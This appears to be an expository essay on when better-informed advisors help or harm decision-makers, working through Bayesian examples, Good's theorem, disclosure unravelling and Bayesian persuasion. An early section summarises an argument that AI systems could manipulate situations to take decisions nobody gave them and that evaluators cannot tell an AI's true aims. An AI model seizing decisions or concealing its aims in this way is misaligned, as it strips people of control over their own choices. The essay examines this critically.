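# Better-informed advisors and human decisions: when advice helps, when it harms, and how dependence differs from capture

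## The question and the argument for suspecting a better-informed advisor

A better-informed advisor is a person or system that knows more than a decision-maker about the facts on which a decision depends, and reports to the decision-maker before the choice. Doctors play this role for patients, civil servants for ministers, mechanics for drivers, and AI chatbots now play it for much of the public. People seek advice because the advisor knows more, but this gap in knowledge has also long been a reason for distrust, since a person who needs advice is usually badly placed to judge it. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists have studied when such advice improves decisions and when it makes them worse. A related dispute concerns capture, in which an advisor's influence repeatedly moves decisions away from the decision-maker's interests and toward those of the advisor or its sponsor.

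Suppose a man has prostate cancer that has not spread. He can have surgery, have radiation, or leave the tumour alone and have regular tests, which doctors call active surveillance. The best choice depends largely on how fast the tumour will grow, which his urologist can estimate well and he cannot. She recommends surgery, but she is also a surgeon, and *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* notes that physicians often recommend the treatment they specialize in. How much weight should he give her recommendation?

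Now suppose the same man types his biopsy results into a chatbot. No one earns a surgical fee from the answer, but he knows even less about what shaped it. AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes a West Health–Gallup poll from late 2025, in which roughly a quarter of US adults had used an AI tool for health information or advice in the previous 30 days. One woman in the article, Tiffany Davis, asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor, and relies on it to tell her whether something is serious. Some developers compare their models to professionals. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in January 2026 that Claude can be like a brilliant friend with the knowledge of a doctor, and that it should treat users as adults capable of deciding what is good for them.

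In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health consider the information helpful. That is weak evidence that they make better decisions, because a patient never sees how he would have fared under the treatment he turned down.

### The terms, with a worked example

The principal is the person or body with the right to make the decision, here the patient. The advisor is the urologist or the chatbot. The state is the unknown fact that the best decision depends on, here the kind of tumour. The principal's prior is the probability he gives to each state before he hears the advisor's report, and his posterior is the probability he gives it afterwards. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a mathematical study of AI advice, uses the same set-up. Its decision-maker starts from a known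 prior, the advice changes her belief about the state, and she may then gather more information before she acts.

An example with two states and two actions shows how this works. The tumour is either aggressive or slow, and the patient chooses surgery or surveillance. (In a similar game in *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?*, a patient has a minor or a severe disease, and only the physician can tell which.) The numbers here are illustrative. The prior probability of an aggressive tumour is 30%. On a scale from 0 to 100, surgery scores 70 in either state, since it removes the tumour but leaves side effects. Surveillance scores 100 if the tumour is slow and 20 if aggressive.

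The expected utility of an action is the average of its scores, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Surveillance has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 and surgery has 70, so without advice the patient chooses surveillance. Surgery becomes the better choice once the probability of an aggressive tumour passes 37.5%.

Suppose he then asks his family doctor, who is honest but fallible. She calls the tumour aggressive in 80% of aggressive cases and, by mistake, in 20% of slow ones. Of 100 such patients, 30 have aggressive tumours and 24 of those hear "aggressive"; 70 have slow tumours and 14 of those hear it too. Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior, is the same count written as a formula:

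P(aggressive | report) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

At 63% he should have the surgery. If she calls the tumour slow, the chance that it is aggressive falls to 6 in 62, or about 10%, and he should stay with surveillance.

The family doctor's error rates reflect her skill, but an advisor with a stake in the outcome can choose what to report based on how the patient will react, which makes the problem a game. If patients agree to surgery whenever they hear "aggressive", a surgeon who gains from operating has a reason to use the word more often. The more often she uses it, the less it should sway a patient who knows her habits. The game is in equilibrium when neither party would gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same, and the patient's beliefs match the surgeon's actual reporting habits.

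### The argument, premise by premise

The case for suspicion runs as follows:

1. The advisor knows more than the principal about the facts that matter.
2. The principal cannot check the advisor's reports.
3. So the principal's choices follow the advisor's reports.
4. So the advisor in effect decides.
5. So the decisions no longer serve the principal's interests.

People have made versions of this argument for at least a century. The sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* that the political master always faces the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a king, a parliament or the people. A 2024 version from AI Impacts, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* by Katja Grace and colleagues, starts from the premise that AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions. It argues that people will therefore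 hand most decisions to these systems, which will also be able to manipulate situations to take decisions that nobody gave them. Humans would then lose control of the future, which would turn out badly by human values.

Few people dispute that a specialist knows more. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in a 1963 article on uncertainty and medical care that medical knowledge is so complicated that the physician must know far more than the patient about what a treatment will do, or at least that both believe this. He added in a footnote that physicians may once have known little more than their patients, but that the belief was what mattered for market behaviour. A patient's decisions don't improve, however, if he defers to someone who only seems to know more. The specialist's advantage is also partial. A urologist knows more about tumours, but the best choice also depends on which side effects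 the patient could live with, and the patient knows more about that.

The claim that the principal cannot check is common in the economics of credence goods, which are goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying them. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* distinguishes two gaps in the customer's knowledge. He does not know what he needs, and he may also be unable to verify what he got, as when a patient cannot tell a cheap drug infusion from an expensive one. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that AI systems are harder to check than most tools because they give so few signs of failure. A radiologist can see that a patient has stopped holding his breath during a scan and will pause the machine, but someone reading an AI system's output often has no such cue that the output is bad.

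A principal who cannot verify an individual report may still have other ways to check the advisor. Arrow mentions second opinions, which offer some protection at a price, and long experience with the same seller, though he thought severe illness gives a patient too few trials to learn from. Weber describes rulers who surrounded themselves with councils to keep one expert in check with others. The argument therefore also has to assume that such checks are unavailable or too burdensome, which will be true of only some decisions.

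An uncheckable report also doesn't compel anyone to act on it. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which some users trust their own judgment too much and do worse for it, while others adopt the system's recommendation when it is wrong. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the principal believes the report and acts on it. There is some evidence that prostate cancer patients do this. *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making* found that men who saw a radiation oncologist in addition to other doctors were more likely to choose radiation over surgery, after adjustment for age, race, other illnesses and tumour risk. It also cites a study of 85,088 men that found a strong association between the type of specialist a man saw and the treatment he received. But men who already lean towards radiation are presumably more likely to see a radiation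 oncologist. The paper also cites a smaller study, of 167 patients, that attributed the pattern to patients' preferences as well as physicians' bias.

Suppose the patient does exactly what the urologist recommends. If she reports that the tumour is aggressive exactly when it is, his treatment depends on the tumour, and she informs him of its state much as a thermometer informs a parent wondering whether to call a doctor. She decides for him in a stronger sense only if she could bring about the operation by misreporting the tumour and would do so for her own purposes. Inferring that she decides for him because he follows her advice therefore requires a premise about her honesty.

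Weber was suspicious of officials, but he argued that their being indispensable does not settle how much power they have, since slaves were indispensable too. In his best-known example of official power, Prussian officials ignored Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom. Those officials carried out orders as well as giving advice, and an advisor who can only report has fewer ways to exercise power. In a similar objection to its own argument, AI Impacts says that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will.

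The last step is the least supported, because an advisor who decides everything might decide well. The argument needs a premise about the advisor's aims. *The effect of priming on fraud* supplies one for commercial sellers. Because the customer cannot observe the quality he received, the seller has a strong material incentive to cheat him, for example by replacing an engine that needed only a tune-up. That incentive depends on how the seller earns money as well as on the gap in knowledge. A mechanic on a flat salary has much less reason to lie, though he knows just as much about engines. Arrow drew nearly the opposite lesson from the gap. He argued that because patients cannot enforce standards, society has developed licensing, professional obligations and the expectation that a physician's advice be free of self-interest, and that patients delegate decisions because they rely on these protections.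 He thought the ethics bound physicians less tightly in practice than in theory.

An advisor's aims are also separate from its honesty. A surgeon who sincerely overrates surgery tells her patient nothing she believes is false, but he may still have an operation he does not need. Conversely, an advisor with a stake in the outcome may report everything it knows because the law requires it or to protect its reputation. Game theorists have worked out in detail how much information an advisor conveys when its aims differ from the listener's and it can say anything without penalty.

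Defenders of suspicion have a good reply, an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI Impacts quotes. An eight-year-old with no adult ally inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it. Many adults apply, but he cannot learn from interviews, work trials or references which of them have his interests at heart and which can merely appear to. On this view, the principal can check neither the facts nor the advisor's aims, so he cannot settle the missing premise either way. The analogy shows that good conduct during hiring is poor evidence of an applicant's aims, though not that any particular applicant is bad. It leaves open what the child should presume in the meantime.

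### Worse than what?

The conclusion that advice leaves the principal worse off is ambiguous without a stated alternative. Critics of advisors often conflate three claims: that the principal does worse than he would with no advisor, worse than he would with a less-informed advisor, and worse than he would if he knew what the advisor knows.

The worked example distinguishes these. Suppose the urologist knows for certain which kind of tumour each patient has. She calls every aggressive tumour aggressive, but she also calls 40% of the slow ones aggressive. Of 100 patients, 58 are then told their tumour is aggressive, and 30 of those 58 have an aggressive tumour. Given that diagnosis, the probability of an aggressive tumour is about 52%, so even a patient who knows how often the urologist mislabels slow tumours should have the surgery.

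| What the patient has to go on | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| No advisor | 76 |
| Family doctor: honest, wrong in one case in five | 83.8 |
| Urologist: always knows, calls 40% of slow tumours aggressive | 82.6 |
| The urologist's knowledge, in the patient's own head | 91 |

This urologist is better than no advisor but slightly worse than the family doctor, who knows less. If she instead calls 90% of the slow tumours aggressive, a patient who keeps following her reports gets 72.1, less than he would have got alone. A patient who has noticed the habit puts the chance of an aggressive tumour at only 32% when she reports one, so he keeps to surveillance and gets 76. In this example, whether the patient does worse than he would with no advisor depends on how he uses the advice as well as on how the urologist gives it.

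Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that advice is worse than no advice, a researcher needs a comparison with people who decide alone. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) adopts this benchmark. It holds that an AI advisor should add as much value as it can to what the human achieves alone, and should not reduce that value when it has nothing to add. The paper counts the practical costs of advising as part of the value. *Does AI Help or Harm?* scores only the quality of the final decision. It leaves out the cost of gathering information because the decision-maker often bears that cost privately and an analyst can hardly observe it. A tool that saves an hour but makes choices slightly worse could therefore pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

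Two advisors can only be compared fairly if each has the same kind of principal. Accuracy alone does not settle which advisor is better. *The Value of AI Advice* points out that a model that performs worse overall may be the better advisor to a particular expert if it is strong where that expert is weak. Whether this comparison or the one with no advisor matters more depends on what the principal would otherwise have done. AP reports that about three in ten of the recent AI health users in the Gallup poll did not want to pay for a doctor's visit. For those who would have seen nobody, the relevant alternative is no advisor, but Davis could have called her doctor, so her alternative is another advisor, quite possibly a better-informed one.

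With advice, the principal can do no better than someone who has the advisor's knowledge. No report drawn from what the urologist knows, for example, can take the patient above 91. Almost every advisor falls short of this ceiling, which is not a sign of harm. The gap measures how much is lost between the advisor's knowledge and the decision. Giving the principal some of the missing knowledge does not always reduce that loss. *The Value of Private Patient Information in the Physician-Patient Relationship* models a government that tries to curb overprescribing by helping patients assess their own condition, and finds that this can make matters worse. Where physicians have strong incentives to overprescribe, only a substantial improvement in patients' information helps the average patient. The result depends on the patient who is only just willing to follow an expensive prescription, because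 better information can change who that patient is.

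## What truthful advice is worth to someone who uses it well

The family doctor in the worked example is honest, but she misjudges one tumour in five. A patient who knows her error rate can expect to do at least as well with her report as without it. This holds for any free report in any decision, as long as the listener updates by Bayes' rule, picks the option with the highest expected utility and meets a few further conditions. Philosophers usually credit this result to the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a 1967 note.

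Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Someone betting on a racehorse can work out its chance of winning from the jockey alone, or from everything he knows about the race. Ayer asked why he should bet on the second figure if each is correct relative to its evidence. Good answered that the bettor expects to win more by using all his evidence. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that several people preceded Good. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left an unpublished proof, the logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

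### Why a free report cannot lower expected utility

*Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer* (Green, 1982) includes a payoff table simple enough that the reader can do the whole proof by hand. The principal chooses between two acts, and the two states are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 2 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 4 |

Without advice, A has an expected payoff of 1 and B has 2, so the principal takes B. Suppose an honest advisor names the state and is right three times in four, whichever state it is. After hearing "state 1", the principal gives state 1 a probability of 3/4. A is then worth 1.5 and B only 1, so he switches to A. After hearing "state 2", he gives state 1 a probability of 1/4 and takes B, which is now worth 3. He hears each report half the time, so with the advisor he expects (1.5 + 3)/2 = 2.25. With an advisor who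 was never wrong, he would expect 3.

To see why the figure could not have fallen below 2, let p be the probability of state 1. The expected payoff of A is 2p and that of B is 4(1 − p). Both are straight lines when plotted against p. The best payoff the principal can get at each p is the higher of the two:

v(p) = max{2p, 4(1 − p)}

This curve follows B's line down from 4 to 4/3 at p = 2/3, then A's line up to 2. It is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two of its points never passes below it. The upper edge of any collection of straight lines is convex (Tamuz 2026, *The Value and Cost of Information*), so the argument works for any number of acts.

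The proof also needs the fact that the posteriors average out to the prior. A principal who expected a report to make him, on average, more confident of state 1 ought to be more confident already. Here the posteriors are 3/4 and 1/4, equally likely, and their average is the prior of 1/2. The curve's height is 1.5 at 3/4 and 3 at 1/4. The line joining those two points passes through 2.25 at p = 1/2, where the curve is at 2. The advice is worth the difference, 0.25, and convexity guarantees that this difference is never negative.

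Good's own proof does without the picture. Write E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible reports, and U(A | E) for the expected utility of act A after report E. Then

max over acts of [Σ P(E) × U(A | E)] ≤ Σ P(E) × [max over acts of U(A | E)]

On the left-hand side, the principal has no advice, so he must pick one act whatever the report would be. On the right-hand side, he picks the best act for each report. He could still ignore the report and pick the same act every time, so the right-hand side cannot be smaller.

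The two sides are equal when the same act is best after every report. If the advisor were right only 60% of the time, a report of "state 1" would raise the probability of state 1 to 60%, short of the two-thirds at which A overtakes B. The principal would choose B after either report, so the advice would be worth nothing, even though it is relevant and true more often than not. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), which published his previously unpublished proof, found that any relevant knowledge brings a gain, but it assumed that people can adjust their actions by small degrees, which a patient deciding whether to have an operation cannot do.

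The guarantee applies to the principal's expected payoff, so he can still lose in a particular case. In every eight decisions in the example, the advisor will on average lead him to switch to A correctly three times, gaining 2 each time, and wrongly once, losing 4. The expected payoff also depends on the principal's own probabilities. In Torsell's reconstruction, one of Hosiasson's arguments shows that a better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much if the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events. The other drops that assumption and shows only that the bettor expects to win at least as much, given the bettor's own probabilities.

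*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) interprets the theorem from the perspective of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In this interpretation, a Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself. An advisor is like that more informed self only if it wants what the principal wants. Green observes that when the two have the same utilities, the principal can simply announce that he will act on the reports in the way that suits him best, and the advisor has no reason to misreport.

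### When one advisor is better than another for everyone

The theorem compares a report with no report. To compare two sources, economists and statisticians use an ordering usually named after the mathematician David Blackwell. One source is more informative than another if, in every possible decision problem, a person can use the first to achieve any result achievable with the second. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) took this definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

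Nobody can check every possible decision problem, so Blackwell compared sources directly by testing whether one is a garbling of the other. One source is a garbling of another if someone who knew nothing about the state except the second source's reports could produce the first's by adding random noise. Suppose the advisor who is right 75% of the time sends her report through an assistant who reverses one message in ten at random. The principal then hears the right state 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, and his expected payoff drops from 2.25 to 2.1.

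A garbled source cannot be better than the clear one, because anyone with the clear reports could add the same random noise himself and then act as he would have on the garbled ones. The converse is harder to prove. If one source serves every decision-maker at least as well as another, then the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for problems with two states. Sherman and Stein extended it to sources with a finite number of possible reports, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

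The noise can be hypothetical. Even if two doctors examine a patient separately, the test is only whether adding noise to one doctor's reports could reproduce how often the other gives each report in each state. Green therefore calls this "quasi garbling", and he adds that the test amounts to solving a set of linear inequalities.

For many pairs of sources, neither one's reports can be reproduced by adding noise to the other's. This is true of the family doctor and the urologist who calls 40% of slow tumours aggressive. When this urologist says "slow", the patient can be certain the tumour is slow, and no amount of noise added to the family doctor's fallible reports would create that certainty. But the family doctor's "aggressive" raises the probability of an aggressive tumour to 63%, while the urologist's raises it only to 52%. Adding noise to the urologist's reports can only average the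 probabilities they lead to, so it cannot raise one to 63%. Which doctor is better depends on the patient. With surgery scored at 70, the family doctor was slightly ahead, at 83.8 against 82.6. A patient who minds the side effects less, and scores surgery at 80, gets 87.6 from the family doctor and 88.4 from the urologist. Both doctors' reports are garbled versions of what the urologist knows, so disclosing all of it would be at least as good for either patient.

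### What the theorem takes for granted

The guarantee depends on five conditions:

1. The report is free.
2. The principal knows how reliable it is.
3. He updates correctly and then chooses the best act.
4. He acts for himself: the person who learns the information makes the choice, and makes it by his own aims.
5. Nobody else changes what they do because of what he knows or will know.

Good required only that a report's cost be negligible, but a report can have drawbacks other than its price. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out who the novel's villain is. He would rationally refuse, because the answer would spoil the novel, which he prefers. Some patients may feel the same about a prognosis. The principal's utility also depends on his time and effort, so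 the theorem allows a well-advised person to check less and make worse decisions if this saves him enough trouble.

The patient misjudged the urologist's reliability and was hurt by continuing to follow advice that called 90% of slow tumours aggressive. In Green's table, a principal who thinks the advisor is right 75% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, expects 2.25 but gets 1.8, less than the 2 he would have had on his own. The opposite mistake hurts him less here, because a principal who wrongly thinks a good advisor useless ignores her and still gets 2, missing only the gain from her advice.

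Someone can also know an advisor's accuracy and misuse it, for instance by taking "state 1" to mean that state 1 is certain. Anyone who does this with a 60% accurate advisor also ends up with 1.8. The condition on updating can be looser than Good's, however. His proof assumes that the principal learns something for certain, but a patient may leave a consultation unsure what the doctor meant. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) showed that the result still holds for uncertain evidence if the principal revises his beliefs using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's generalization of Bayes' rule.

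Green devised his table to show that a principal can end up worse off when an advisor with different aims becomes better informed.

### Losses that arise because others react

In a game, the fifth condition often fails. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two manufacturers of the same product who each decide how much to make. For illustration, suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If neither firm sees the other's choice, each makes 4 units in equilibrium, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

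Now suppose the second firm, the follower, sees the leader's output before choosing its own. The leader makes 6 units. The follower's best response is to make 3, which brings the price down to 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9, which is 7 less than the follower earned without this free and accurate information.

She could ignore what she saw and make 4 units as before, but with 6 units already coming to market she would earn only 8. So once she has looked she cuts back, and the leader counts on it. If she could prove that she had not looked, she would earn 16 again. Good's argument relies on the assumption that a principal who ignores a report ends up where he would have been without it. That assumption fails here because informing the follower about the leader's output changes that output. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls the missing condition act-state independence,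 meaning that what the principal does, including whether he looks, must not affect which state he faces.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that almost any game allows some small change that gives a player more information and leaves her worse off, if there are no prior limits on how the game may change. This shows that such losses are possible, but it doesn't mean that information usually hurts.

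In another of Schwarz's cases, the other party has already acted. A psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would pick if you had no evidence, and has put a dollar in that one. Someone who watched her offers you a note naming the box, and you are 90% sure that the note is right. You can expect the full dollar if you leave the note unread, but only 90 cents on average if you read it, because you will then take the box it names. Schwarz concludes that leaving it unread is better, using causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about.

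*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) identifies a different kind of loss, in markets where people trade to protect themselves against risk. Its example is a community of identical people who own corn now and will own more next year, 200 units in a good state and 80 in a bad one. Each has an expected utility of 9.54. If one of them secretly learns next year's state, he can sell his claims to corn in the state that won't happen and raise his expected utility to 10.21 at his neighbours' expense. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust, nobody can gain by trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54, so the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

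When people's holdings differ, a public forecast can make all of them worse off. Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 bushels in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, another's does the reverse, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Before they know the weather, they can agree to split whatever grows, and each is sure of 50. If a forecaster announces the weather before they agree, the farmer with a crop coming has no reason to share it. Each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing before the announcement. The average is still 50, but anyone averse to risk would prefer to be sure of it. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

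Hirshleifer called the harm a "distributive risk"; later economists describe it as a loss of insurance. The forecast does no damage if the farmers have already struck their bargain, and he thought it more realistic to assume that people have traded before the news arrives. He also noted that a forecast has an offsetting benefit if people can act on it, for example by planting a different crop. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one model, in which public information helps people protect themselves individually but weakens the insurance they get by trading with one another. Where trading protects people better than they can protect themselves, even free and precise information leaves society worse off.

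## What an advisor must tell for its advice to count as truthful

Someone who asks an advisor to be truthful may want it not to lie, not to mislead, or to tell everything it knows that bears on the decision. These standards can have very different consequences for the principal.

Suppose the all-knowing urologist from the earlier example gains from operating, and tells every patient about a man who died after putting off surgery. The story is true, so she has not lied. But if her patients all take it as a comment on their own tumours and have the operation, they average 70 on the scale used earlier, compared with 76 without an advisor. A report misleads a listener who would draw a different conclusion from it if he knew how the advisor chose what to say. She has misled these patients, because they would conclude nothing from the story if they knew she told it to everyone. Patients who do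 know this ignore the story, keep to surveillance and average 76. They are not misled, but they have learned nothing about their own tumours. With full disclosure, she would tell each patient which kind of tumour he has, and they would average 91.

A patient who sees through the story might also learn from the urologist's silence. If she has a biopsy report, she would gladly show it to anyone whose tumour is aggressive. If she shows him nothing, he can therefore conclude that his tumour is slow, which is what full disclosure would have told him.

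### Why silence can give the advisor away

Economists call this result unravelling. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both set it out in 1981. Both papers consider a seller who may be vague or silent but cannot say anything false, for example because buyers can check his claims. Grossman counts a seller as truthful if he says nothing, or if he says that a one-ounce diamond weighs at least half an ounce.

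His main example is a seller of closed boxes, each of which holds between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows the number. The seller can write the exact number on the box, or "at least" some number, or nothing. For illustration, suppose that every number is equally likely and that buyers pay a dollar for each apple they expect to find.

If buyers assume that an unlabelled box holds the average number, 50, then any seller with more than 50 apples will label his box. The unlabelled boxes now hold 50 at most and 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 will label theirs too. That brings the average below 13, and the process continues until only the empty boxes have no label. Grossman reaches the same conclusion in one step. A seller with three apples could have written "at least three", so a buyer can take a blank box to be empty. Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly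 six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven".

Milgrom gives a short proof that covers every possible report at once. Let x be what the seller knows and r what he reports. He could always have proved x, so he will never choose a report that gives the buyer a lower estimate of quality than x would:

E[quality | r] ≥ E[quality | x], for every x

A buyer who understands the seller's habits does not overestimate quality on average, for the same reason that posteriors average out to the prior. The two sides of the inequality therefore have the same average. Since one side is never below the other, they must be equal in every case that can arise, so the buyer ends up with the estimate he would have had if the seller had told him everything. A seller with poor goods can profit from a vague report only if sellers with better goods give the same report, but those sellers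 would do better to prove the quality of their goods.

The argument relies on buyers who assume the worst of anyone who is vague, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". It does not rely on competition or reputation, because Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. Grossman wanted to know what a law that compels disclosure would add to a law against lying, and where his argument holds, it would add nothing. A later section describes experiments that test whether real people are as sceptical as the argument requires.

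### When silence stays ambiguous

The buyer must know that the seller has the facts. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is seldom possible. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces high quality but keeps quiet about low quality, so when he says nothing, buyers cannot tell whether he found low quality or learned nothing.

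An example shows how much a seller can gain by keeping quiet about a worthless product. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and sellers test their products, but one test in five is inconclusive. Of 100 sellers, 40 know that their product is good and say so. The other 60 keep quiet, 40 because they know that theirs is worthless and 20 because they don't know. Ten of these 60 have good products, so a buyer should pay about 17 for a product from any of them. Sellers who know that their product is worthless get 17 instead of nothing, mostly at the expense of the honest sellers whose tests were inconclusive.

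Disclosure must also be free or nearly free. Suppose apples sell for $1 each and labelling a box costs $5. A seller with ten apples then clears only $5 by labelling the box. If every box with up to ten apples is blank, buyers will pay the same $5 for a blank box, so sellers gain nothing by labelling those boxes. Expert knowledge is often far harder to convey. Grossman observes that a doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could easily say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could check it.

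The listener also has to know what the advisor wants. Every apple seller wants buyers to expect more apples, so buyers can take a missing label as a sign of fewer apples. A patient who doesn't know whether his doctor prefers to operate can't tell whether a missing test result is good or bad news. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium under fairly general conditions, including that the advisor can prove any true claim and has preferences that always run in the same direction.

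Even when all this holds, an advisor may be able to stay vague if the principal's decision is yes or no. An apple seller gains a dollar for every extra apple he can prove he has, but a surgeon gains nothing by making a patient more certain once the patient has agreed to surgery. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that an advisor with a strong case may then be willing to give the same report as one with a weaker case.

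Suppose that of 100 patients, 30 have aggressive tumours, 20 borderline and 50 slow. For a borderline tumour, surveillance scores 80 and surgery still scores 70, so borderline patients should choose surveillance. The surgeon tells both the aggressive and the borderline patients only that their tumour is "not slow". Surveillance would average 44 for that group, so even a patient who reasons correctly should choose surgery. The 100 patients then average 85, slightly below the 87 they would average with full disclosure but well above the 72 with no advisor.

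### Honest evidence from a chosen inquiry

Unravelling can reveal only what the advisor knows, and advisors often choose what to learn. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) examines an advisor who makes that choice in secret. Under certain conditions, the listener still learns exactly what the advisor discovered, but the advisor may have deliberately avoided learning much.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far an advisor can sway a rational listener by choosing what to investigate. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, guilty or not. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask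 the expert witnesses. The judge knows how he chose to investigate, and the law requires him to report everything he finds.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no inquiry, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 times. With a fully accurate inquiry, she convicts the 30 and is right every time. The prosecutor prefers an inquiry that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are then guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting them. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. If the prosecutor incriminated slightly fewer innocent people, she would strictly prefer to convict. The other 40 defendants are all innocent, and she acquits them.

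| Inquiry | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 |
| One that always settles guilt | 30 | 100 |

The judge knows that only 30 of the defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the inquiry to win as many convictions as possible. She still convicts 60, because on the evidence each of them is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent.

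No inquiry could win the prosecutor more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are. Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the same figure with a graphical method that also works for other problems. It plots the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's probability of guilt. The payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from 50% up. An inquiry splits the prior of 30% into posteriors that average 30%, and the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at 30%, of the line joining the points on the graph for those posteriors. The highest such line runs from a payoff of 0 at 0% to a payoff of 1 at 50%. Its height at 30% is 0.6, or 60 convictions per 100 defendants.

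The judge is right in 70 of 100 cases with or without the inquiry. Good's theorem rules out anything lower, because she knows how the prosecutor designed the inquiry and updates correctly. The inquiry raises convictions from 0 to 60 without improving her accuracy, which is the least benefit the theorem allows. Her 30 mistakes change from acquitting guilty people to convicting innocent ones.

A stricter judge gets better evidence. If she thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt. The prosecutor can then get at most one innocent defendant convicted for every nine guilty ones, so he wins about 33 convictions per 100 defendants and she is right about 97% of the time. But she still gains nothing by her own weights, because the roughly three wrongful convictions count as much as the 30 wrongful acquittals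 they replace.

This prosecutor meets all three standards of truthfulness. He says nothing false, the judge gives the result exactly the weight it deserves, and he withholds nothing he knows. Her loss comes from what he chose not to find out. The same arithmetic applies to an advisor who knows the truth in every case but follows an announced rule for reporting it less precisely, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a school that awards coarse grades. If that kind of advisor disclosed everything, the listener would be right 100% of the time instead of 70%.

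The example assumes that the advisor must report his results. US prosecutors have such a duty. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, cites *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 case in which the Supreme Court required them to disclose evidence favourable to the accused, and notes that they will gladly share the rest. Most advisors have no such duty, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if the advisor may withhold results, as long as the listener knows which inquiry took place and can check whatever the advisor reports. The listener can then treat a missing result as bad news for the advisor, as the apple buyers do.

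*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) considers an advisor who investigates in secret. In its example, a product is good or bad with equal probability. A customer who adopts it gains 1 if it is good and loses 3 if it is bad, so she should adopt it only if she is at least 75% sure it is good. The company repeats a test as often as it can and shows her one favourable result if it has any. She does not know how many tests it could run.

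In one version of the example, the company can run one test half the time, two tests a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time, and so on. The test passes every good product and one bad product in five. A customer who thought the result she saw was the only one would be 83% sure the product was good. If she allows for failed tests the company may have hidden, she is exactly 75% sure. She adopts the product in two-thirds of cases, as often as if the company had publicly committed to the inquiry that suited it best, and on average she gains nothing. Because the company can hide failed tests, the customer discounts whatever it shows her, so it has to use a more demanding test.

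### The same report, taken as complete

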